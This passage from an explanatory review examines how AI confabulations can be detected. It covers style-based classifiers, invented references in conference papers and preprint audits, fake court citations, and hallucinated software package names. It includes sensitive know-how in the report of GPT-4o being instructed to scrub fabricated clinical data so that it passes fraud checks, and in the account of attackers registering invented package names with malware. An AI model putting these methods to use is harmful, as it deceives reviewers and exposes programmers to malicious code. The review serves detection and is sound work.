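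False replies had the higher average score in all three sets, but the size of the gap depended on who wrote the replies. The averages for false and true replies were 0.620 and 0.518 in FaithDial, and 0.658 and 0.561 in BEGIN. Given the spread of the scores, each gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, comparable to the best cues to human lying. However, people wrote the original replies in FaithDial, and BEGIN mixes human replies with those of GPT-2 and other early systems.

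In HaluEval, the averages were 0.655 and 0.638, with an AUROC of about 0.53. The most story-like quarter of the true replies scored slightly higher than the most story-like quarter of the false ones. ChatGPT wrote the false replies for the test set, while the true replies are reference answers from the underlying dialogues, so even this small gap could reflect a difference between authors.

The larger gaps in the score may also partly reflect how much content the replies had. The "true" category in FaithDial includes replies that the annotators marked as generic or uncooperative. A reply that politely avoids the question contains little that could be false, but also little that resembles a story.

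Sui and colleagues also describe false replies as more coherent than true ones, but they don't compare the two directly. Instead, they find that more story-like text is slightly more coherent across all the replies. The relationship is statistically clear with 65,287 observations, but the model's pseudo-R², a rough measure of how much it explains, is only 0.004. Since false replies were only somewhat more story-like, this is very indirect evidence that they are more coherent.

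### When different authors write the true and false answers

The suspicion about HaluEval applies to many tests of fabrication detectors. The easiest way to build such a test is to take correct answers from an existing collection, usually written by people, and ask a model to write false versions. A detector can then score well by distinguishing human writing from model writing, which is the style shortcut.

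MedHallu, a medical test set that Pandit and colleagues published in 2025, has this flaw because its true answers come from people and its false ones from a model. A commercial AI-writing detector rated one of the false answers 72% AI and its true counterpart 3%, although both sentences list the same four bone proteins in the same order.

In *MEDFABRIC*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much the shortcut helps and then tried to remove it. They started from MedHallu's questions and had GPT-4o rewrite each human answer in its own words without changing the meaning. GPT-4o then made a false version by introducing a single factual error into the rewritten answer. In one pair, increased mortality in trauma patients "with" head injuries becomes increased mortality in those "without" them. In another, the protein TNF-α becomes IL-6, and in a third, a threshold of 60 becomes 50. Swapped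 terms make up 54% of the errors and altered numbers about 30%. Most of the rest are reversed negations.

The team discarded false answers that differed too much from the true ones. They also showed each pair to an AI judge and kept the false answer only if the judge wrongly preferred it. This left 646 pairs. Three annotators with biomedical training reviewed 120 of them. The team settled the annotators' disagreements by checking the full source documents, and confirmed a factual error in 85.8% of the reviewed pairs. In most of the others, the false answer added a claim that the source neither supported nor contradicted.

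Kwok and colleagues then trained two kinds of classifier that could not check facts. One used only style: word and sentence length, variety of vocabulary, punctuation, and the share of function words and hedges such as "may". The other used the frequency of single words and two-word phrases. They scored both by balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on true and false answers, so guessing gives 50%. They also used ROUGE-L to measure how much the wording of paired answers overlapped. This score is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and identical texts score 1.

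| Answers compared | Style classifier | Word-frequency classifier | Median overlap in wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedHallu: true by people, false by a model | 80% | 88% | 0.23 |
| MEDFABRIC: true by people, false by GPT-4o | 72% | 70% | 0.54 |
| MEDFABRIC: both by GPT-4o | 42% | 31% | 0.95 |

On MedHallu, a program that only counts words can find the fabrication nearly nine times in ten. When GPT-4o wrote both answers, neither classifier found a useful signal. The best result on these matched pairs was 56%, from a simpler version of the style classifier. Kwok and colleagues attribute it to length, because a minority of the fabrications add a clause. A larger classifier, based on the language model DeBERTa and trained on the matched pairs, gave every answer the same label. GPT-4o's own score as a detector, however, rose from 60 to 91 when it received the correct passage to check against.

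A classifier with no information should score about 50%. The 31% is probably lower because of how the test split the answers. The classifiers trained on four fifths of them and labelled the remaining fifth, and the two answers in a pair could presumably end up on different sides of the split. A false answer in the test portion would then have a nearly identical answer in the training portion labelled "true", and a classifier that matches words would wrongly give it the same label. If so, the 31% reflects the near-duplicates, and the same effect could also have hidden a weak style signal. Keeping both answers in each pair on the same side of the split would show whether this happened.

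This experiment gives strong reason not to treat high scores on MedHallu, or on tests built in the same way, as evidence of a signature. It is much weaker evidence that confabulation has no style of its own. GPT-4o had the correct answer and the supporting passage in its prompt when it wrote each false version, so these are closer to deliberate falsehoods written on request than to confabulations. The editing also changed two things at once, since the answers in each matched pair share both an author and nearly all their words. If two answers differ in a single word, any trace in the sentence structure, hedging or choice of details will be the same in both. And because the team kept only the fabrications that had fooled an AI judge, they may have thrown out those with a recognisable style.

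When a model fabricates something without being asked to, it often writes much more than one wrong word. It may compose a whole reference or judicial opinion, and missing knowledge could affect every choice in the text. An earlier version of MEDFABRIC is a little closer to this case. It has 258 pairs in which a model wrote both answers but the wording overlaps far less, with an average overlap of 0.23. Running the same classifiers on those pairs would help separate the effect of shared authorship from the effect of tiny edits, although these fabrications were also written on request.

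A proper test of style would use one model's answers to comparable questions, written without instructions to invent anything. It would include roughly equal numbers of true and false answers, and no topic would appear in both the training and test sets. Lee and colleagues came closest, since GPT-3 wrote all their answers without such instructions, and their results barely exceeded the base rate. But those answers were very short and came from models now several generations old. Longer text could still show a modest difference in style, perhaps about as large as the cues to human lying. That would be far too weak to justify accusing an author, though it might help an editor decide which passages to check first.

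## The invented reference: plausible titles and details that do not match

A reference gives a work's author, title, venue and date, which must all be true of the same work. An examiner therefore has more to compare than in a sentence of ordinary prose, which has little to compare except its style. When each field is only a likely guess, the fields rarely all match one work.

### One invented reference, field by field

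Most of the 100 invented references that GPTZero found in NeurIPS papers have no known original. For one of them, the researchers who cited it later supplied the reference they had intended. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues printed both versions in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*.

The invented version credits Mehdi Azabou, Micah Weber, Wenlin Ma and others with "Mineclip: Multimodal neural exploration of clip latents for automatic video annotation". It gives the source as arXiv, an online archive of research papers, and the year as 2022. The intended work is "Mine your own view: Self-supervised learning through across-sample prediction", which appeared on arXiv in 2021. Azabou is its first author, but Weber and Ma are not among the nine others listed in the correct reference.

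| Field | Checked alone | Compared with the other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Azabou is a real researcher in machine learning | No paper by this group has this title |
| Title | Normal vocabulary for the field | No paper has this title |
| Venue | arXiv exists and hosts papers of this kind | It has no paper with these authors and title |
| Year | Plausible | Agrees with the identifier, which starts with the digits for October 2022 |
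| Identifier | Correctly formed, and leads to a real paper | That paper is unrelated |

Every field passes when checked alone, and the year matches the identifier. The link leads to a real paper, so a reviewer would have to read that paper's title to notice the problem. The name Azabou, the word "Mine" and the archive apparently come from the real reference, and the model presumably filled in the rest.

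A few of the other 99 contain contradictions that a reader could notice without looking anything up. One has a publication year of 2024 but an arXiv number from February 2025. At least five have runs of consecutive digits, such as 1234 or 4567, in their page numbers or DOIs (digital object identifiers, the permanent codes publishers assign to papers). Real papers sometimes start on page 1234, so such a run is only a reason to check.

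*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which models recombine real-sounding surnames from a field into author lists that match no paper, and attach respectable venues to titles those venues never published.

### How the NeurIPS references went wrong

Ansari sorted the 100 references by their most obvious fault. In 66, which Ansari calls total fabrications, nothing matched any real work. Another 27 mixed real and invented details. The main fault in four was an identifier that led to a different paper. Two were unfinished templates, and one attributed a plausible but nonexistent title to a researcher who had written similar papers.

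The mixed references can be the hardest to spot. One credits nine power-systems researchers with a 2020 paper on stability controls. They did publish a paper together that year, but it had a different title and appeared elsewhere. Another credits Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba with "DeepFM". "DeepFM" is the title of a real paper, but the authors, conference and year come from a different one.

Ansari also gave each reference a second label for a further fault. Of the 66 total fabrications, 50 had a title plausible for the field. Across the whole set, the second label for 29 references was an identifier that led to another work.

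That last figure looks too high. Only about 22 of the 100 references contain a complete arXiv number, DOI or web address. According to the comments Shmatko and colleagues published with the list, 13 arXiv numbers lead to a different paper and two more lead to a paper with a similar title. In five other references, the journal details match an unrelated article. Even if Ansari counted journal details as identifiers, the total would not reach 29.

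Ansari calls these cases "identifier hijacking" and describes the combination of faults as a layered deception. A simpler explanation is that arXiv receives thousands of papers each month and numbers them consecutively, so almost any number in the right format leads to a real paper. An invented DOI is less likely to match a real one. Five of the references include a DOI, and the comments describe four of those as fake or nonexistent.

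Checking whether a DOI works is not enough to tell whether a reference is real. Morley, in *The fake citation landscape*, gives published examples, including a nonexistent paper on thyroid nodules whose DOI leads to a different article and a real dental trial with an invalid DOI. Morley works for a company that sells citation checking, but anyone can look up these examples.

Ansari's categories are also less firm than the percentages suggest. Ansari classified the references alone, and put the Mineclip reference among the total fabrications although it has a real first author and corresponds to a real paper. The finding that all 100 references had more than one kind of fault follows from the procedure, which gave every reference two labels.

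A NeurIPS paper cites a nonexistent paper called "Neuralrgb-d", and an earlier preprint contains the same error. The preprint and the NeurIPS paper both describe a method called NFL-BA, so they are almost certainly versions of the same work, and the researchers probably reused their own bibliography. Ansari suggests instead that the reference came from a model that had learned it from the preprint.

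Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, tested the same 100 references with software. Their program searches Semantic Scholar, an index of more than 200 million papers, for the closest real paper and scores how well each field matches from 0 to 100. Titles scored 62 on average, while author lists scored 8 among the 78 references where the program could read them. The year matched in 12 of the 100.

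The program combines these into one score, with 60% of the weight on the title, 25% on the authors and 15% on the journal. A reference needs 80 to pass, so one with a perfect title and journal but no matching author gets 75 and fails. Only six of the 100 passed. Two of the six had an author list that the program couldn't read, so it used the title score instead.

The program picks the closest paper mainly by its title, and a title made from a field's usual vocabulary will resemble something in an index of that size. The high title scores therefore don't mean that the model started from the matching paper. The low author scores are more informative, but Neralla and colleagues tested no genuine references, so their results don't show how many genuine ones would also fail.

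### Which fields fail most often

The NeurIPS set contains only references that reviewers missed and GPTZero then caught. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) measured errors more systematically in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They asked nine openly downloadable models, without web access, for references on 50 computer science topics. The models supplied 5, 10 or 15 references at a time in eight citation styles, about 108,000 in total.

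The team checked each field against OpenAlex, a large open database of publications, and passed unclear cases to an AI model with web search. Two experts reviewed 200 of the labels and agreed with 93% of them. The table gives the share of correct fields when a model had to supply 15 references.

| Field | Worst model | Middle model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 3.4% | 9.1% | 13.3% |
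| DOI | 6.4% | 20.2% | 53.5% |
| Venue | 12.5% | 25.5% | 38.6% |
| Title | 10.9% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| Year | 21.5% | 33.6% | 40.6% |
| Whole reference | 0.4% | 2.3% | 8.0% |

Every model was least accurate on authors. Among the descriptive fields, venues were the next least accurate, followed by titles and years, which were about equally accurate. Chen and colleagues write that this order held for every model, but one small model trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning got venues right slightly more often than titles. The accuracy of DOIs varied too much between models to give them a consistent rank.

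Citation style made almost no difference to accuracy, but the first two references in a list were more accurate than the rest. The models probably start with the works they have learned best.

Authors may come last partly because an author list has more parts to get right. If a model recalls each of five surnames correctly 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole list right only 33% of the time. An editor should therefore distinguish a list that is missing one name from a list that names none of the paper's authors.

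The DOI figures may be too high. When a reference included a DOI, the checking software used it to find the record for comparison. A DOI that led to the wrong paper could therefore have counted as correct, while the title and authors counted as errors. The best model got 53.5% of DOIs right but only 40.2% of titles, so at least 13% of its references had a DOI marked correct and a wrong title.

Models that can search the web make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for the full details of 931 real papers. The author field was now among the most accurate, at 91%, while issue numbers (72%) and DOIs (76%) were the least accurate. The models left out about 10% of all fields and invented only 1.8%.

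Part of this reversal comes from the task. The prompt already contained the title and the first author's name, and the main scoring rule checked only the first author's surname. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname to match, accuracy fell from 91% to 80%, most often because the model left out co-authors.

They also found two patterns of failure. Sometimes only one field was wrong, such as a page number. In other cases, when the authors or year were wrong, the venue and DOI were usually wrong too, which suggests that the model had given the details of a different paper.

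People make bibliographic errors too, so a mismatch doesn't show that a model wrote the reference. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) compared conference papers on high-performance computing from 2021 and 2025. Some references in the 2021 papers already had missing or extra authors, but this was much less common than in 2025. References with reworded titles and references to untraceable papers appeared only in 2025. A reworded title is therefore more suspicious than a faulty author list, although Bienz and colleagues could not prove that a model had produced any particular error.

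### A classifier that reads only the reference

All these comparisons need a database. Naser tried to avoid needing one by training a classifier on only the text of each reference. If it worked, invented references would have distinctive textual features that anyone could check offline.

The data are 69,557 references from the ten commercial models described earlier. Naser's matching software had confirmed 40,529 of them as real and labelled the other 29,028 hallucinated. Naser calculated 27 features of each reference, such as how many words the title has, whether it contains a colon or a number, how many authors are listed, how recent the year is, how long the journal's name is, and whether there is a DOI.

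The best classifier was a gradient-boosted model, which combines many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the previous ones. Naser trained it on four fifths of the references and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every reference had been tested. It reached an AUROC of 0.876 and labelled 79% of the references correctly, compared with 58% if every reference were labelled real.

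No single feature came close to this, and the best, the year, had an AUROC of only 0.619. A simpler classifier that adds up the features with fixed weights reached 0.726. Much of the signal must therefore lie in combinations of features.

The most telling individual features concerned the authors and the year.

| Feature | Labelled hallucinated | Confirmed real |
|---|---|---|
| Authors listed, on average | 1.81 | 2.07 |
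| Length of the author list | 21 characters | 29 characters |
| References containing "et al." | 5% | 22% |
| Age of the cited work in 2025 | 10.5 years | 11.7 years |

A model that has not learned an author list may write one or two likely names and stop, which would explain these differences. The differences are too small to judge a single reference by. Suppose a list has 90 real references and 10 invented ones, with "et al." as common in each group as in Naser's data. Flagging every reference without "et al." would catch nine or ten invented ones, but also about 70 real ones.

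To see whether the result carried over to new models, Naser trained the classifier on nine models and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each of the ten. The AUROC averaged 0.834. It was highest for GPT-4o-mini, at 0.916, and above 0.83 for six others. It dropped to 0.761 for GPT-5-nano, 0.739 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.672 for Kimi K2.5.

### What the classifier may have learned instead

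The result depends on the definition of "hallucinated". Naser's software gave each reference a matching score of up to 100 points, with 60 for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. A score of 80 or more confirmed the reference as real. References that scored from 65 to 79 counted as probable matches, but the main analysis and the classifier treated them as hallucinated too.

A model may cite a real paper whose title has ten distinct words but leave out its three-word subtitle. The cited title then shares seven of the ten words with the record, which gives 42 points, and the correct year adds 20. If the authors match fully, the total is 82 and the reference counts as real, but if a shortened author list gets only half the author points, the total is 72 and the reference counts as hallucinated.

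The software partly allowed for shortened author lists, so the penalty may often have been smaller. But author overlap helped determine whether a reference was labelled "hallucinated", and features of the author list then helped predict that label. The finding that "hallucinated" references list fewer authors is therefore partly circular.

The year raises a similar problem, because recent papers often exist both as a preprint and as a published version with a different date. A real reference can lose up to 20 points as a result.

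A spot check suggests that these problems affected most of the labels. Of the references labelled hallucinated, 58% scored from 65 to 79. Naser had an AI model with web search check 75 references from this band, and it found 71 to be real. The earlier figure, that about a tenth of the unmatched references were real, came from a separate sample of 75 that scored below 65.

If both samples are representative, about 17,300 (60%) of the 29,028 "hallucinated" references were real papers. Counting the middle band as real lowers the range of hallucination rates across models from 11.4–56.8% to 9.3–23.8%, and Kimi K2.5 replaces Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model with the highest rate.

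So the classifier mostly learned to distinguish clean from messier references to real papers. That could still be useful, but it isn't the same as detecting invented references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, uses a different definition. It does not count a reference as hallucinated merely because authors or a venue are missing, as long as the remaining details are correct and identify a real work.

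The same scores produced Naser's breakdown of error types.

| Type | Matching score | Share of "hallucinated" references |
|---|---|---|
| Probably real | 65–79 | 58.3% |
| Near miss | 50–64 | 31% |
| Distant chimera | 30–49 | 4.7% |
| Outright fabrication | below 30 | 6.0% |

Naser concludes that models mostly distort real references and rarely invent new ones, whereas Ansari found mostly invention. The two results conflict less than they seem. Naser's largest group consists mainly of real papers that the software failed to confirm. An invented reference can also count as a near miss. If its title shares half its words with a real title, it earns 30 points, and a year that matches by chance brings the total to 50. Ansari could have classed the same reference as a total fabrication.

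Distant chimeras made up 37% of GPT-5-mini's unmatched references and 29% of GPT-5-nano's, compared with between 1% and 3% for most other models. Naser suggests that the newer OpenAI models fail differently, by writing references only loosely inspired by real work.

The classifier could also have scored well by recognising particular papers. Famous papers appear many times in the data, because all ten models answered the same prompts three times each. Title length, year and journal name together could be enough to identify a paper the classifier had already seen labelled as real. Holding out one model doesn't prevent this, since the other nine cite many of the same papers.

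Claude Haiku 4.5's references overlapped least with those of the other models, which could help explain its poor result. Low overlap doesn't explain the result for GPT-5-nano, which shared many references with GPT-5-mini and was still hard to classify.

The classifier could also be relying on subject area. About 50% of the references in structural engineering were unmatched, compared with 27% in language processing and AI. Journal names and typical numbers of authors also differ between these fields, so the classifier could do better than chance from the field alone. Similarly, a recent publication year could partly reflect a prompt that asked for recent work, since those prompts produced more unmatched references.

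The prompt asked for all author names, but the average reference in the data lists only about two. Either the models shortened the lists or the software that extracted them did. In a submitted manuscript, the use of "et al." often depends on the journal's rules and the author's reference software, so the number of listed names may not be a reliable feature outside the experiment.

Naser has published the data, so a better test could leave out the middle band or count it as real, keep all copies of a paper and all references on a topic on the same side of the split, and compare references within one field. The AUROC could fall if the classifier relied on repeated papers, topic or field. It could also rise, because the current labels count thousands of real papers as fabricated.

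## Traces across many documents: papers, court filings, data and software

Naser's labels went wrong because matching software often fails to find real papers. This makes it risky to call any particular unmatched reference invented, but it matters less when estimating how many invented references a large collection contains. The software also missed real papers before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If the share of unmatched references was steady until then and rose afterwards, the rise gives an estimate of how many are invented, though it doesn't show which ones. Epidemiologists estimate deaths from an influenza wave similarly, by counting deaths above the usual number.

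In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They used three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv for biology, and SSRN for social science and law) and a tenth of the recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed biomedical research.

### The rise above the old error rate

Their software first looked up each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them. Many of the rest were websites and other non-academic sources, or titles the software had extracted badly. Removing the non-academic sources and cleaning up the titles reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. The team then searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles. The share still unmatched after that search was fairly flat until late 2022 and then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. The table gives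 the estimated excess over the earlier level in August 2025.

| Archive | Excess as a share of all references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |

Extending the trends to December gives an estimate of 146,932 invented references for 2025. Almost two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central. The team checked only a tenth of the papers there and apparently scaled up the result, so an error in that sample would affect the estimate most.

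The excess includes anything that made references harder to match after 2022. For instance, indexes may not yet list very recent papers, and businesses that sell fake papers may have grown. But Zhao and colleagues also found evidence that language models contributed. They estimated each arXiv subfield's use of the models from the wording of its abstracts, and subfields with heavier use had higher rates of invented references (a correlation of 0.44). Individual papers followed the same pattern. The timing doesn't fit perfectly, because researchers took up chatbots as writing aids in early 2023, well before the steepest rise. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later rise came with AI search and research assistants, which produce citations automatically.

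The estimate is probably too low in one respect. The software checks only titles, so it counts a reference with a real title and invented authors as real.

Most of the increase came from papers with only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by 0.1 points. Authors usually seem to have accepted a model's suggestions, most of them real, without checking every one.

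### Credit for people who did not write the paper

It is harder to describe the invented references than to count them, because they are mixed up with real ones that the software missed. If the unmatched share in some month is twice its old level, about half of that month's unmatched references are probably invented. Zhao and colleagues therefore give each unmatched reference a probability p of being invented and a probability q = 1 − p of being an ordinary matching failure. Matched references get zero for both. The team then fits an equation:

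y = α + γ + δ + βp + θq + ε

Here y is the trait under study, α is a constant, γ and δ adjust for field and date, and ε is random error. Nearly every unmatched reference in the early months is an ordinary failure, but later months contain more and more inventions. This changing mix lets the regression separate β, the difference in y associated with invention, from θ, the difference associated with ordinary failures.

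On arXiv, authors named in invented references were 22% less likely than those in real ones to match anyone's publication record. Those who did match a real person tended to be prominent, with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors named in comparable real references. The share with male names was 6.4 percentage points higher. Invented references also listed smaller teams. In many fields the last author is the senior one, but the share of references in which the last author had the stronger record was 12 percentage points lower among the invented ones.

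Most of this fits a model that fills each field with a likely entry and has no particular tendency to put the senior author last. But the method could explain some of the researchers' prominence, because the team linked a name to a real researcher only if the citing paper resembled that person's work, and a prolific researcher has more papers that it could resemble.

Some of these traits also appear when a model cites real papers. In *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o suggest references from memory for 10,000 published papers and compared the suggestions with the papers' actual bibliographies. Earlier studies they review found that models favour highly cited work, shorter titles and papers with fewer authors. In the new experiment, a classifier given only how the references in a list cite one another was right 61% of the time, compared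 with 50% for guessing. The best classifier that was also given the content of the titles reached 93%. A whole reference list can therefore be identified fairly reliably as a model's selection, even if the works exist.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in real papers with unmatched references, where the valid references also leaned towards productive and highly cited authors. A bias towards prominent names is therefore at least partly a sign that a language model helped write the paper, rather than that a particular reference is invented. Author names that match no known researcher may be a better sign of invention, although new researchers and misspelt names will also fail to match.

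People who cite invented work tend to be less experienced. On arXiv, last authors on papers citing invented work had 62% fewer earlier publications than those on comparable papers, and in PubMed Central they had 27% fewer. Papers by one author or a small team had the highest rates of invented references. These authors may know the literature less well, and they have fewer colleagues who might notice a strange title.

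### Why a Lancet audit found far fewer

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a second large audit, appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covered nearly 2.5 million papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, from January 2023 to February 2026, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

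The growth agrees with Zhao and colleagues' results, but the rate is far lower. In the last quarter of 2025 the audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. It checked an average of about 39 references per paper, so roughly 0.013% of the references checked were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues' figure for PubMed Central a few months earlier was 0.27%, about twenty times as high.

Most of the gap probably comes from which references each team examined. Topaz and colleagues checked only references that carried a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives to each article it lists. They compared the cited details with the article with that number, and searched four databases if the two didn't match. A paper that doesn't exist has no such number, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if it carried another article's number. The audit left out the 23% of references without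 an identifier, where we would expect most invented references to be.

A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) raises the same objection and suspects that publishers' software attached many of the identifiers by loose matching. The commenter searched reference lists for works credited to both "Doe J" and "Smith J" and found more than 300 suspicious articles, including a materials science paper with at least nine invented references that lay outside the audit.

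The two audits also differ in what they count as a fabrication. Topaz and colleagues identify particular references. Reviewers checked 500 results and estimated the precision at 91%, which would mean about 3,700 of the 4,046 were correctly flagged. Nobody measured how many fabrications the audit missed. An editor could use its list to contact the authors. Zhao and colleagues' estimate gives a better idea of the total but doesn't identify which references are fabricated. Both audits found fabricated references spread thinly across papers, and in the *Lancet* audit 91% of the affected papers had only one or two.

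### Invented cases in court filings

No comparable estimate exists for court filings. The best record is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin. It mainly lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out mere allegations and inventions that courts missed or chose not to mention.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools.

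Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The database had 1,455 cases in mid-May and has gained 879 since. If the second quarter's decisions were spread evenly, only about 700 of the added cases can date from after mid-May, so about 175 were probably older decisions added late. The counts for the latest quarters are likely to grow in the same way.

The explanation is also uncertain. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT. GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3.5, but the later GPT-5.1 did significantly worse than GPT-4o, at 6.57%. People without a lawyer account for about 60% of the US cases in Charlotin's database, and many of them presumably use free tools. Paid tools may have improved more, and lawyers may be checking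 more carefully now.

The six invented cases that the court named in *Mata v. Avianca*, a suit against an airline, all pair a plausible surname with a real airline. They are Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, Shaboon v. Egyptair, Petersen v. Iran Air, Martinez v. Delta Airlines, Estate of Durden v. KLM Royal Dutch Airlines and Miller v. United Airlines. Any one of them looks reasonable on its own, since passengers do sue airlines.

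Another recurring fault is a real citation attached to the wrong case name. Liu and colleagues list it among five types of error they found in court filings, along with nonexistent cases, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and real cases that don't support the argument. An invented but plausible volume and page number often lead to a real opinion, much as an invented arXiv number leads to a real paper. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal databases, have occasionally linked an invented case to the real one at the same citation, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

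In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested four earlier models on 5,000 real cases from each of the three levels of US federal courts. They asked questions such as who wrote the opinion and which earlier cases it cited. On questions with a checkable answer, the models' error rates ranged from 58% (GPT-4) to 88% (Llama 2). The models made fewer errors on prominent cases and courts. Dahl and colleagues worry about a legal "monoculture", in which people who rely on the same few models all receive the same narrow picture of the law. Current models make far fewer errors, but a preference for the famous also appears in the references from 2025 that Zhao and colleagues studied.

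An invented case can also enter the official record. Judge Castel attached the fake Varghese opinion to his sanctions order as a warning, and Westlaw and Lexis both imported its full text, with working links between the fake citations. Within a few days, both replaced the text with an image. UNC Law Library found that only one other court has cited Varghese since, in a decision that disciplined a lawyer over invented cases.

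### Patterns in invented data

The same statistical approach works inside a single data set. One invented age, such as 47, looks ordinary, but a few hundred can show a pattern. In a real sample with a wide spread of ages, about a tenth should end in each digit. Among 300 patients, about 30 should have ages ending in 7, give or take about five, and 50 would be very hard to explain by chance.

In 2023 *Nature*'s news team asked the biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and his colleague Zewen Lu to examine a fake clinical data set on eye surgery that researchers had produced with GPT-4. Many patients' names did not match their recorded sex, according to an excerpt of the story on AI Scholar, and measurements from before and after the operation were uncorrelated. Real data should show a correlation, because patients who see poorly before an operation usually still see somewhat worse than others afterwards.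 The last digits of the patients' ages were also unevenly distributed.

As in an invented reference, each column of the data looks plausible alone, but the columns don't fit together.

A later test in *JAMA Ophthalmology* shows that a determined user can remove most of these traces. In November 2024, Taloni, Coco and colleagues had GPT-4o produce 12 data sets for three fictional eye studies. They ran 304 checks on the data and found 103 signs of fabrication. Mismatched names, first visits at a weekend and near-zero correlations came up twelve times each, miscalculated ages nine times and repetitive last digits seven times. The team then gave GPT-4o detailed instructions for avoiding these faults and had it produce 12 more data sets. This time only 14 of 304 checks found signs of fabrication, and four data sets passed as authentic.

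Fourteen flags is about what genuine data might produce. If each check wrongly flags a genuine data set one time in twenty, 304 checks will raise about 15 false alarms. Some of the improved data sets still had suspiciously shaped distributions, but the number of flags alone would no longer show that they were fabricated.

All of these data sets were fabricated on request, so they are closer to fraud than to confabulation. A fraudster has a strong motive to run the same checks before submitting and remove any faults they reveal. The faults in a chatbot's bibliography will usually remain, because a researcher who trusts it isn't trying to hide anything.

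### Package names that several models invent

Programmers build software from packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that anyone can install by name from a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a model writes code, it sometimes calls for a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can then register that name and fill the package with malicious code, and the next programmer who follows the model's suggestion will install it.

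*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) examines 576,000 code samples written by 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages suggested by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for openly available models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names. Many of these names recurred when the model received the same prompt again, as stable confabulations do. An attacker who publishes malicious code under an invented name needs the model to suggest that name again.

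Security researcher Bar Lanyado tested how many people would download a package under a name that models had invented. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* says Lanyado noticed models repeatedly recommending "huggingface-cli", when the correct name is "huggingface[cli]". Lanyado published a harmless package under the wrong name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Automated systems that copy whole registries probably account for some of these downloads.

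Different models also invent the same package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave Spracklen and colleagues' prompts to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package mentions were invented. The models invented 2,282 different names, 104 of which appeared in the output of all five. Those 104 names, less than 5% of the total, account for about 42% of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). Five models guessing independently would hardly ever agree on a name, so something must lead them to the same ones.

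Churilov suggests two causes. One is that tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, and the developers all train their models on much the same tutorials. The other is that models may extend a naming rule too far. For example, "@ember/service" is a legitimate name inside programs that use the Ember framework, but it can't be installed separately because Ember ships it as part of a larger package. More than half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by a single character.

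An earlier version of the study had counted 127 shared names. Churilov found that 26 entries on the earlier list came from correct code, because the name that a Python program uses for a package can differ from the name used to install it. (The package PyYAML, for example, appears in programs as "yaml".)

Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, at least one of them with malware. A programmer who now looks up one of those 25 names will find that it exists, which makes the fabrication harder to detect.

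Fabricated references may be spreading between papers. In their last step, Zhao and colleagues accept an unmatched title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it. This rescues real works that the indexes lack, but it also lets through a fabricated reference that has spread. They found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that other papers cite but that lead to no publication. Some authors may have copied the reference from an earlier bibliography, and others may have received it separately from a model, so an editor who finds the same untraceable reference in two unrelated manuscripts shouldn't take the repetition as confirmation that the work exists.

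## Asking again: semantic entropy and other consistency checks

When a model gives the same answer in separate conversations, it can't have copied one answer from another, so the agreement is evidence that it has learned the fact. A reference shared by two manuscripts is weaker evidence that the source exists, because one author may have copied an invented reference from the other.

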